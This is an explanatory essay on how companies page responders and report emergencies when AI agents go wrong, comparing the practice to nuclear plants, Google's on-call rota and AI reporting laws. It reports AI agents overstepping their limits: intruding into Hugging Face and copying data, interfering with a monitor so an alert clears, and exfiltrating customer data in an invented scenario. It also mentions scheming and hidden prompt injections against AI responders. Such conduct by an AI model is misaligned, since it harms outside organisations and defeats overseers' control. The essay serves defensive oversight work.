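Facebook regularly ran "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. This practice helped its engineers restart safely in 2021, when a surge of demand could have caused new crashes. But they had never simulated losing the entire backbone, and regaining access went badly. Rogers had an emergency plan and trained its staff every year, yet Xona Partners concluded from the missing backup connections that nobody had thoroughly tested the plan.

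A useful drill removes the channel that people expect to use. The organiser could tell responders to switch off mobile data and company Wi-Fi, then send a page marked as a drill. Team members have to reach each other and pause a harmless test agent by some other means. The organiser records how long it takes to reach the first person, how many people are in contact after 15 minutes, and when the agent stops. After its outage, PagerDuty planned monthly tests of its emergency procedures, including the backup for its status page.

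Most of these drills can take place during the day because they test equipment and instructions, rather than how people perform when sleepy. One or two a year should happen at night, when the spare phone may be uncharged in a drawer.

Responders need their contact list on paper because the digital copy may be on the system that has failed. It should fit on one sheet and include:

- two phone numbers for each responder, on different networks where possible
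- numbers for the data centre, the paging supplier and the cloud provider
- the account number or phrase that each supplier will ask for
- home addresses, for those who agree to share them
- the place to meet and the date of the list

Each responder can keep one copy of the contact sheet at home and another in a work bag. The sheet should contain no passwords, since someone will eventually lose a copy. Addresses are sensitive too, and a company may prefer to leave them in a sealed envelope with its security guard. Replacing the sheets every three months will catch most changed numbers, and the company should ask people to destroy the old ones.

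The meeting place is for when responders can't reach each other. The instruction has to be simple enough to follow without discussion: "If you can't contact any colleague for 30 minutes during an outage, go to the office." Somebody needs a metal key, because electronic badges may not work. The building should have a battery or generator and a network connection from a second provider. If staff live in different cities, each city needs its own meeting place, connected to the others by satellite.

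Meeting in person can help with an outage that lasts all day, but it is too slow for an agent that will finish copying data in an hour. Rogers' staff took more than two hours to reach their operations centre.

### What a small team can afford

A five-person company can't pay for every channel in the table. It can estimate what a backup is worth by multiplying three numbers:

*chance of a serious incident in a year × chance that all the usual channels fail during it × loss that a timely page would prevent*

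Suppose the chance of an incident each year is 10%, the chance that every alert channel fails during it is 5%, and the preventable loss is $1 million. The expected loss from failed alerts is then $5,000 a year. Second SIM cards for a team of five, at $10 a month each, would cost $600 a year, so they are worth buying if they remove even an eighth of that risk. A driver on standby every night would not be worth paying for, because that would cost far more than $5,000 a year.

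The expected loss depends heavily on the chance that the channel fails during an incident. If the team's agents can affect the network that carries its pages, that chance might be 30%, which raises the expected loss to $30,000. The team should then spend more on separating the channels, or remove the agents' access to that network, which may cost nothing.

An automatic pause also makes a backup channel less valuable. If the pause would prevent 90% of the damage when nobody answers, the backup protects only the remaining $100,000, and the expected loss falls from $5,000 to $500 a year. For many small teams the pause is the best purchase, as long as it doesn't depend on the same network as the pages. They could then add the free measures, such as a printed list, a second number in the paging software, a meeting place and a drill twice a year. Second SIMs and a battery for the home router cost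 little more. A satellite messenger makes sense mainly for a team whose agents would keep running through a long blackout and could do serious harm before the power came back.

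## How nuclear plants and AI developers must report emergencies

When an AI agent threatens people outside the company that runs it, somebody has to warn them in time to protect themselves. American nuclear plants have detailed rules for emergency warnings. Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to tell state and local authorities. The main AI laws allow between one day and 15 days for reporting an incident.

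### Four classes, each with prepared actions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides emergencies at nuclear plants into four classes. This table follows the NRC's *Emergency Classification*. "Alert" is the name of a class here, not a message to a responder.

| Class | What is happening | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Something could reduce the plant's safety | Staff get ready and begin handling information systematically |
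| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Major failures of equipment that protects the public, or likely failures | Emergency centres fill, radiation monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff go to their posts |
| General Emergency | Serious core damage is happening or close, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Authorities begin protective actions for the public that they planned beforehand |

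Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are the conditions that determine its emergency class. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* requires plants to base these levels partly on instrument readings inside the plant, such as the pressure in the containment building. Operators can therefore declare an emergency before any radiation escapes. The plant agrees on its first list with the state and local authorities, and the NRC approves it. The plant and the authorities then review the list every year.

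This preparation saves time during an emergency. A county official who hears "Site Area Emergency" can send people to their posts without first finding out which pump has failed.

### From the first reading to the regulator

Suppose an instrument passes an action level at 3 a.m. The operators have until 3:15 to declare an emergency and until 3:30 to notify the state and local authorities. If people nearby have to act immediately, the warning system should let officials reach them by about 3:45. The NRC may be the last to hear, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires operators to call it right after the local authorities and within an hour of the declaration, here by 4:15.

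It makes sense for plants to notify local officials before the NRC, because local officials can evacuate people and the NRC mostly can't. The company remains responsible for making the plant safe, although the NRC's chair can step in and direct the work on site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Incident Response*.

The first 15 minutes begin when the readings are available to the operators, even if nobody has understood them yet. The regulations forbid operators from treating this time as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid declaring an emergency. A company that started its clock only after finishing an investigation could take weeks to report and still meet its deadline.

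An NRC guide says plants must report emergencies by telephone to the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed at all hours. Plants call through a dedicated telephone system, or use an ordinary phone or any other method that works if that system fails. The duty officer asks which action level applies and what could make the emergency worse, and may keep the caller on the line to speak to managers. For an Alert or anything more serious, the plant must also open a data link within an hour that sends readings to the NRC automatically. Operators must keep reporting as the emergency develops, including any plant behaviour they don't understand.

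Keeping two people on duty around the clock for a year takes 17,520 hours of work, according to *Evaluation of NRC's Headquarters Operations Center Staffing*. That is about ten full-time employees working 1,800 hours each. In 2017, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Like Bonnie Tyler, NRC is Holding Out for a HERO* reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had fewer qualified people staffing the centre than its own rules required.

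Nuclear plants test their lines to the NRC and to nearby state and local governments every month. Their communication plans list the job titles of the people in charge at both ends and their alternates, and the equipment has backup power. A monthly test can still miss a recent mistake. Optus used an address that had been out of date for only a week, so a test on a random day of the month would have had roughly a one in four chance of exposing the mistake in time.

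Every two years, each nuclear plant holds a full exercise with the outside authorities. Over eight years, the exercises must include an attack on the plant, an emergency that quickly becomes severe, and one with little or no release of radiation, so that staff don't come to expect the same ending each time. After each exercise, staff hold a formal critique, and the plant must correct any weaknesses.

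Severe reactor accidents are so rare that much of the evidence that the scheme works comes from exercises, where people are usually awake and expecting trouble. The scheme may also change, because the NRC (2026) proposed in July to let all types of reactor use more flexible emergency planning.

### What AI developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

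California's 24-hour rule requires AI developers to report to whichever police or public safety agency suits the incident, although Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) says the report goes to Cal OES. A developer would have to work out whom to call while the danger was growing.

Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers a secure online portal for reports but lists no telephone number for urgent incidents. Cal OES also runs a State Warning Center that takes calls about other emergencies around the clock. The center could take calls about AI too, if its staff had a specialist to consult and a list of contacts at developers and cloud providers.

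Most of the law's triggers require that harm has already occurred. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

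The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and overseen by the state's Department of Financial Services, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. That deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but it still lets a developer wait three days before filing a written report.

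In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. For other harms, a developer can have up to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

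None of these laws requires the office that receives a report to have anyone on duty at night.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The two House bills of July 2026 would grant emergency powers, but officials would still need someone to alert them in time to stop an AI system.

China has published emergency guidelines for generative AI services with four levels of severity. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, said in a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey that it had a round-the-clock duty roster, a named incident commander, and a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies. OpenAI described on-call rotations in the same survey but did not mention a government contact who would answer at night. Both accounts are self-reported, and a duty roster can fail in practice.

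### Why a deadline is not an alert

A reporting deadline sets the latest time at which a company may tell the authorities, while an alert has to reach someone on duty who can do something useful. In the invented Sunday incident, the monitor flagged the agent at 3 a.m. and the agent would finish copying customers' data at 4:03, so an alert had to reach that person before 4:03 for them to interrupt the copying.

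| Rule | Latest time for the first outside notice |
|---|---|
| Nuclear clocks, counted from the monitor's flag | 3:30 a.m. Sunday |
| 24 hours | 3 a.m. Monday |
| New York's 72 hours | 3 a.m. Wednesday |
| California's 15 days | 3 a.m. on the Monday 15 days later |

The last three rows apply only if the law covers the incident and the clock starts when the incident is flagged. California's law probably wouldn't cover it, because stealing data doesn't directly injure anyone. Only the first notice would leave time to act, about 33 minutes, and it would still have to reach the right person. A county emergency office could do little, but the company hosting the outside server might be able to block the transfer.

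When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face, the day after it began stopping the test. A 24-hour limit starting from that discovery would have required a notice by 21 July, when the company told the public anyway. A limit starting from the first clear warning, as in the nuclear rule, might have required a call on 27 June, two weeks before any data left Hugging Face. There was a similar delay in the Medicare break-in, where OpenAI spent four weeks checking a breach it had already recorded.

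Slow reports are useful for other purposes. The European reports cover the chain of events and the root cause, which a company rarely knows in the first hour. Investigators can compare these reports and warn other developers about a shared weakness. Nuclear plants also file slower reports, within four or eight hours, on events less serious than an emergency. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly says that SB 53's reporting system should ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", and the fifteen-day deadline is reasonable for tracking them.

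Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about California's 24-hour rule, which they think lets the state respond rapidly to emergencies. This could be true for dangers that grow over days. For example, if a model has helped someone plan a biological attack and that person is still collecting materials, police could do a great deal if notified within a day. But agents that took over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in less than 13 hours would have finished before the notice was due.

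OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, but mainly in areas other than incident reporting. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reported that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach other organisations' security. This would help a developer notice an incident like July's sooner, but the developer still might not have to tell anyone outside the company unless the reporting rules changed too.

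### Proposals for faster escalation

A year before the July intrusion, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Their report for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also found that developers' safety policies differed on how to escalate risks. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, and that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. A government desk can't prepare actions for each severity level if every developer uses a different scale.

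*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed attempt at common thresholds. Its framework uses a series of questions to classify an incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard". "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

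The framework's first questions are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether other rules already cover it. Three kinds of event then lead straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its model. The framework checks the remaining incidents for links to earlier ones, severe harm, cross-border effects, irreversible damage, and near misses that reveal a wider weakness.

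The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the two "alert" incidents involved the agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer. The researchers chose it as an example of loss of control, yet it didn't meet the condition for immediate escalation. People applying the framework at 3 a.m. could easily disagree about such a case.

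Gomez and colleagues criticize existing laws persuasively. A developer may detect that its weights are being stolen but never learn what the thief does with them, so a rule that requires a report only after injuries may never apply. World Health Organization rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues also object that under SB 53, incidents are assessed one at a time. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to treat computer failures with the same cause as one incident. A similar rule for AI could catch a series of small intrusions like the early probes of Hugging Face.

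*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe, with evidence for each. One claim might be that the model can't help an amateur break into a well-defended network. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

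This trigger doesn't depend on injuries, and the developer has to think about it in advance. But developers would write the claims themselves, so a developer that promised less would have fewer incidents to report. Ortega's proposal also covers only models already released to the public. The July intrusion happened during an internal test, though Ortega accepts that companies could in principle write such cases earlier.

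*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what authorities should do after an emergency is reported, and focuses on catastrophic incidents. For accidents, such as a group of agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like a reactor's emergency shutdown. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends that officials instead escalate in planned steps, because the system may adapt to each one. The steps range from mild measures, such as isolating the system, to extreme ones, such as cutting power to critical infrastructure.

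The framework doesn't cover detection or verification, so it assumes that someone already knows which kind of incident is happening. A responder who has just been woken probably won't know this. The mildest measures in both lists include some form of isolation, which a responder can start before deciding whether the system is resisting on purpose.

### What could replace the pressure gauge?

A reactor has gauges, and nothing measures loss of control over an AI agent in the same way. Critics could fairly say that emergency classes would only put official names on guesses. But nuclear action levels also cover attacks on the plant, which people have to recognise without a gauge. And some signs of trouble with an AI agent are fairly easy to observe. Here is how a few of them might lead to prepared calls outside the company:

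| Observable condition | First outside call |
|---|---|
| An agent has used another organisation's system without permission | That organisation's duty contact |
| An agent is still running five minutes after a pause command | The cloud provider, to cut its power or network access |
| Model weights are leaving the company's network without approval | The government desk, and the network provider |
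| An agent has unauthorised control of medical or power equipment | The equipment's operator, then the emergency services |

These conditions are invented, and an agent that alters its own records could hide some of them unless the company also has independent evidence. The list would also miss some kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that psychological harm from chatbots can build up across many users without any single event to report. Detecting that harm requires regular monitoring of rates, and urgently alerting an official would do little good.

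Low thresholds could also flood the government with unnecessary reports. Reactors have this problem on a small scale, despite their instruments. According to an NRC review of 2020, power reactors declared seven Unusual Events, two of which would probably have been unnecessary under newer guidance. AI companies produce far more flags than they can forward, so they should call only when a condition on the agreed list is met, without waiting to learn the cause.

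If 30 developers each made two such calls a month, the desk would get about two a day, which two people could handle. The NRC also lets companies retract a report if the event turns out not to have met the reporting requirements. The original stays on the public record with the retraction added, so a company can correct a mistake without hiding it.

Companies may worry more about what happens to a report after they make it. A prompt call could reveal a security flaw to other attackers or give a prosecutor evidence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July intrusion, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Lawyers at other developers may now want to read every notice before it goes out, and that review could easily take longer than the incident.

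California's portal accepts reports in confidence. Under the European code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The NRC publishes most reports on the next working day but withholds those about security events. A law could go further and bar prosecutors from using the first urgent call as evidence, while still letting them use the company's records and later reports. The caller could then give the desk the basic facts without waiting for a lawyer.

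## Who gets paged, and in what order

A company has to decide whom to page first when an incident occurs. Companies that run large online services make this decision regularly, and Google has published its approach in detail. Spadaccini and Guliani described it in *Being an On-Call Engineer* (2015), which became a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services.

### Google's rota

Google's on-call engineers agree to start work within a set time of being paged. Google's chapter *Being On-Call* gives typical limits of 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. The limit depends on how long a service can be down. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so if an engineer took half an hour to respond, the outage would exceed that before the repair began.

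For an AI agent, the time budget limits how long a responder can take to answer the page. In the invented Sunday incident, the page arrives at 3:04 a.m., and once the engineer answers, she needs 38 minutes to understand, decide and act. If she took 30 minutes to answer, the agent would stop at 4:12, nine minutes after it had finished copying the data. If she took five minutes, it would stop at 3:47, before it had finished.

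Responders with a five-minute limit can't travel and must keep a charged laptop within arm's reach, according to Google's *On-Call* chapter. With 30 minutes, they can go out for a quick errand. A company should therefore reserve the five-minute limit for agents that could do serious harm within an hour or two.

Many Google teams have two people on call at a time. The primary responder gets the page, and on some teams the secondary takes any page that the primary misses. Google wants engineers to spend at most a quarter of their time on call, so a team in one place needs at least eight people, each on call for one week in four. In a five-person company, the same schedule would put everyone on call two weeks in five. Dropping the secondary would halve that, but then one silenced phone could leave an alert unanswered. Automatically pausing the AI if nobody responds within five minutes could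 partly make up for having no secondary.

Google prefers to split a team between two time zones, with at least six people at each site, because night shifts harm people's health. The two sites then have to spend time coordinating.

Google also limits incidents to two per 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a review. Google wants most shifts to have none. Several pages with the same cause count as one incident.

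This limit protects working time better than it protects sleep. Two false alarms, at 1 a.m. and 4 a.m., might take only half an hour each to dismiss but still ruin a night's sleep. An AI company could set a separate limit, such as one night page per person per week, and treat anything above it as a fault in the monitor. Google's reliability engineers can sometimes "give back the pager" for a troublesome service, so that its developers take the pages until they fix it. If researchers had to take the pages that their experiment keeps setting off, they would have a similar reason to help improve the monitor, though security staff should still receive the most severe ones.

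Google also insists that every page should need human intelligence. If an alert "merely merits a robotic response", software should handle it. This seems to conflict with giving a sleepy engineer a single pause button, since pressing it takes little thought. Software should pause the agent when doing so is safe and disrupts little work. The paged engineer can then find out what the agent touched and who else needs a warning. The button is for the remaining cases, such as when a monitor is wrong so often that automatic pauses would stop most of the company's work.

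### The escalation ladder, step by step

A ladder for the Sunday incident could work like this, provided nobody acknowledges the page:

| Time | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 3:04 a.m. | Pages the primary and starts a five-minute timer |
| 3:09 | Pages the secondary |
| 3:14 | Pages the manager on call |
| 3:19 | Pauses the agent and pages the whole team |

PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* explains that the timer sets how long each person has to respond before the software pages the next, and that it never delays the first page. The default is 30 minutes, which would be too slow here. The secondary's page would go out at 3:34, and if that engineer responded at the usual pace, the agent would stop at 4:19, 16 minutes too late. With a five-minute timer, it would stop at 3:54, even without the automatic pause.

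Paging the manager adds another chance that someone will answer. The manager may have wider authority but probably knows less about the agent, so the page should include the same simple instruction and pause button. The last page, sent to the whole team, should state that the software has already paused the agent, so that nobody rushes to pause it again.

Without a default action, the escalation ladder can run out before anyone responds. PagerDuty can repeat the ladder up to nine times, after which the incident stays with the last person and the notifications stop. With three people and five-minute timers, that would happen after 150 minutes. PagerTree's *Escalation Policies* describes a similar outcome, in which the software marks the alert as "dropped". The company should run the timer for the automatic pause on its own systems, so that the pause still happens if the paging supplier fails.

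Mistakes in an escalation ladder can also be hard to fix during an incident. PagerDuty uses the ladder as it stood when the incident began, so adding a colleague later has no effect until somebody reassigns the incident. PagerDuty also skips any step that has nobody on call. This keeps the alert moving, but the company may not notice the gap in its rota because somebody still answers.

### Acknowledging a page is not starting work

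Acknowledging a page stops the escalation, even if the person who acknowledged it never starts work on the incident. The paging company incident.io offers a partial remedy, described in *Repeating acknowledged escalations*. If the alert is still active after a set interval, from five minutes to four days, the software starts the escalation again from the top. Customers can also have the countdown restart whenever someone updates the incident record, so that the software doesn't interrupt people who are already working.

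For a dangerous agent, the company could treat an acknowledgement as a promise to act within five minutes. If the agent is still running after that and nobody has given a reason to leave it running, the software should page the primary and secondary together. Paging only the primary again could waste another five minutes if that person has fallen back asleep. The software should check the server's own records to see whether the agent has stopped, because someone can update the incident record without stopping the agent.

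### One at a time, or all at once?

Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, and anyone who misses that time never answers. The chance that three people all fail to answer is:

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%*

Reaching that figure takes 15 minutes if the software pages the three responders one at a time, and five if it pages them all at once. This assumes that their failures to respond are independent.

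Now add a 5% chance of a shared fault, such as a failed paging supplier, that prevents anyone from answering:

*0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008) = 0.0576, or about 5.8%*

| Arrangement | No answer after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes | After 15 minutes, with the shared fault | Average number of people it pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 1.24 |
| Two at once, then the third | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 2.04 |
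| Three at once | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 3 |

The shared fault makes it about seven times as likely that nobody answers, whatever the paging order. Paging everyone at once shortens the time until everyone has missed the page from 15 minutes to five, but the chance of that happening is still 5.8%. The same kind of common-cause failure can disable several alert channels, but people can also all be unavailable for reasons other than a phone fault. For example, the whole team might be on one flight or at the same party.

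Paging one person at a time has a small advantage if a network failure is brief. If the network fails for nine minutes, a page sent after ten minutes will get through, while three sent at the start may not. Paging all three people at once provides the same protection if the pages repeat until someone answers.

The main drawback of paging everyone is lost sleep. Across 100 alerts, paging one person at a time disturbs people 124 times, and paging all three at once disturbs them 300 times. But paging all three avoids a delay of five minutes or more in the 20 cases when the primary doesn't answer. The extra pages are worth it for alerts about an agent that could do serious harm within minutes, but not for most other alerts.

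### Do people respond less when others get the same page?

Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people do less because somebody else could act. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* summarises decades of research in which people were less likely to help when others were present, and suggests that the same effect could explain why people ignore emails sent to several recipients. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* gives diffusion of responsibility as one reason for putting a single engineer in charge of each shift's pages. PagerDuty also warns that notifying too many people can confuse them about who owns an incident.

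*What is an incident*, an extract from a practical guide published by Packt, overstates the problem when it says, "If you alert everyone, then you are alerting no one." *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis which found that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can make people more likely to help. In security camera footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. But those bystanders could see the danger and one another, whereas an engineer may read a page alone in a bedroom. A group email may therefore be the closer comparison.

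Data on volunteer rescuers show how often people respond when many are alerted by phone. When someone's heart stops in Denmark, an app can alert the nearest 20 volunteers within 1.8 kilometres. Nielsen, Folke and colleagues (2022) studied 1,877 cases in *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. Each volunteer accepts only about 25% to 30% of alerts, but at least one accepted in 91.9% of cases. Nobody accepted in 17% of cases between midnight and 8 a.m., compared with 6% during the day. Some volunteers were probably asleep, though fewer may also have been nearby.

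The Danish figures show how misleading it can be to assume that people respond independently. If 20 people each had an independent 25% chance of accepting, nobody would accept in 0.3% of cases. In densely populated areas, where the app usually alerted the full 20, nobody accepted in 3.2% of cases, about ten times as many. Some of those alerts went to fewer people, which explains part of the difference.

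The low acceptance rate doesn't prove that responsibility was diffused, because volunteers have no duty to respond and some never see the alert. *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders* reports that in another volunteer scheme, 32% of the people alerted didn't receive the message, mostly because they were away from their phones. Alerting many people can still help. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that in a randomised trial in Stockholm, alerting volunteers raised from 48% to 62% the share of patients who received resuscitation before the emergency services arrived, but the trial did not compare alerting many people with alerting one.

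Paging three engineers would be worse than paging one only if diffusion of responsibility cut each person's chance of answering from 80% to below about 42%. A company can make this effect less likely by naming a leader in the page: "You are leading this. Sam and Priya are your backups." Once somebody takes over, the software should tell the others so they can go back to bed.

### One person in command

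Responders can get in each other's way. In an invented example from Google's *Managing Incidents*, an engineer is trying to rescue failing servers when someone else changes the system without telling her. The servers restart and then fail completely. In an AI incident, a well-meant restart could destroy evidence or set the agent running again.

Google names an incident commander, who assigns the work and tracks the whole incident. Only the operations team changes the system. Another person keeps managers and colleagues informed, and a planner arranges relief for the responders and records which changes people will need to reverse later. The commander does any job that nobody else has taken, so the arrangement also works with two people.

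In a better version of the story, Mary asks her colleague Sabrina to take command so that Mary can concentrate on the repair. A similar division would suit the Sunday incident. The newly woken engineer, who may still have sleep inertia, would pause the agent. Maya in London would then take command, because she is fully awake.

Google recommends handing over command in a live conversation. The outgoing commander says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person clearly accepts. Everyone else working on the incident then needs to know who is in charge. The commander also keeps a shared document recording what people have found and done, on a system that the incident doesn't affect.

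Engineers at Google declare an incident if they need a second team, if customers can see the problem, or if an hour's concentrated analysis hasn't solved it. An hour is too long when responders have only 75 minutes in total. An AI company could instead declare an incident as soon as an agent seems to have acted outside its permissions, and close it if there is an innocent explanation. The Google engineers also think it is better to declare early than to try to organise people hours later.

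### Authority to stop the agent

Suppose the Sunday engineer decides at 3:40 a.m. to stop the agent but needs a manager's permission. Phoning the manager takes one minute, the manager takes six to wake up, and explaining the problem takes ten. These 17 minutes delay the stop from 3:48 to 4:05, and the agent finishes copying the data at 4:03.

Adding people to the escalation ladder makes it more likely that someone answers, but requiring more people to approve a stop makes the stop less likely, because all of them must answer. If the engineer and manager each independently have an 80% chance of answering in time, the chance that both do is 64%. If the company also requires approval from a director with the same chance of answering, it falls to 51%.

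Combining approval with an automatic pause also creates a risk. The engineer's acknowledgement would have cancelled the pause due at 3:19, so an engineer who answers promptly but has no authority could leave the company worse off than if nobody had answered. The company can avoid this by keeping the pause timer running until an authorised person either stops the agent or decides it can continue.

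A simpler solution is to give the permission in advance. Google's advice is to give everyone full autonomy within their assigned role during an incident. An AI company could write:

The engineer on call may pause any agent or training run at any hour without asking anyone. The security lead and the project's owner must both agree before anyone restarts it.

The company should list any agents that are unsafe to pause, and it has to give the engineer credentials that work. A drill can test the credentials by asking the engineer to pause a harmless agent, alone, from home. Someone who has already stopped a test agent several times is less likely to hesitate over a real one. Google says most of its reliability teams expect new recruits to take three to nine months to be ready for on-call work. In one team's training, recruits practised common repairs and then shadowed experienced colleagues.

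Fear of blame can cause delay even when the rules are clear. In the earlier example, a $2,000 pause was worthwhile if it had more than a 0.2% chance of preventing a $1 million leak. At that threshold, 499 out of 500 pauses would be needless. Managers who criticised engineers for these pauses would be criticising them for following the company's own rule.

Google's incident reviews are "blameless", meaning they examine what happened instead of looking for a culprit. In the training example, engineers also knew that colleagues would still consider them competent if they escalated a problem. Google presents these practices as lessons from experience rather than test results.

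An AI company could promise in writing that nobody will be penalized for an honest but needless pause. It could also pay for the lost work from a central budget, so that the engineer doesn't feel responsible for another team's costs. The promise wouldn't protect someone who paused a rival's experiment out of spite. Repeated needless pauses should still lead to a review, which should examine the monitor before the engineer.

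### When an AI agent gets the first page

Google's original chapter dates from a time when people were the first to be paged. In October 2026 its engineers published a rewritten book, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, which also covers AI. Matt Zelesko, who leads Google's reliability teams, said in the company's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE* that he expects engineers to be on call much less. This could also change how Google organises its teams, which it now pairs across two locations for round-the-clock cover.

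*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that responds first to alerts at Google. It investigates several possible causes in parallel and chooses a remedy. It can apply the remedy itself for minor incidents, but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It then waits to see whether the alert clears. If it can't find the cause, or the problem falls outside its limits, it hands its notes to a person. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses all such agents' actions at once.

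Zelesko described a more cautious policy, saying Google "definitely" wanted a human involved when agents change live systems. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the work or to incidents of different severity.

Google reports that giving engineers an AI's best guess at the cause reduced the average time taken to limit an incident's harm by 10%, and that AI-built dashboards reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they covered. Both figures measure AI helping human responders. Google also says that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but gives no error rate.

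Companies that use similar tools from other suppliers provide some outside evidence, but not a controlled test. Junghun Kim, an engineer at the video game company Krafton, spoke in June 2026 at a conference held by Datadog, which sells such tools. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reported that Krafton's average repair time had fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Kim credited the company's response process, not "AI magic", and said Krafton still keeps human responders because AI can make wrong judgements that are hard to reverse. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette's study of security alerts did measure what an AI filter missed, but it covered ordinary attacks on computers.

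AI incidents are a harder case because the AI responder may use the same model as the agent it is investigating, or a similar one, and accept the same bad reasoning. Google's engineers keep the AI that writes code separate from the AI that tests it, to avoid passing on such biases. Text written by the agent could also mislead the responder, for example if it contains hidden instructions, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues list among the risks of using AI in operations.

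A cleared alert is also weaker evidence of recovery when it concerns an AI agent. A web server's alert usually clears because the fault has gone, but an agent's might clear because the agent has interfered with the monitor, as happened in the case that OpenAI disclosed in October. If the company switches off a faulty model, it may also switch off its first responder. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article of the same title by Malesevic and Heiser, says that each of Google's operations agents needs a backup and that the company's emergency plans must allow for AI failures.

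For the most severe alerts, an AI responder should be able to pause an agent, gather evidence and page more people, but not close the alert or lower its severity. A person should get the page at the same time as the AI. People on call would then lose much of the sleep that an AI responder could save them, though AI could still close less serious alerts.

Google's software intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes adding recent changes, similar incidents and possible causes before a person sees it. Paging the engineer first would avoid this delay. In the Sunday incident, the engineer takes six minutes to wake, which would give the software time to add the evidence.

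People may lose their skills if AI handles all the routine alerts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that preserving manual repair skills is counterproductive, and that engineers should concentrate on setting limits for the agents. Google's original chapter advised putting every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who lose touch with a system discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. Google's older advice is safer for AI incidents, since responders may have to work with every AI tool switched off. Teams with few real pages can practise with Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", in which engineers act out a past incident and try to solve it.

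## How OpenAI rebuilt its paging after July 2026

In March 2026, four months before its agents entered Hugging Face, OpenAI described how it monitored the AI coding agents its staff used. Another AI model reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave any problem a category and a severity level, and alerted people who could investigate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI had run the system for five months on tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level, which was meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

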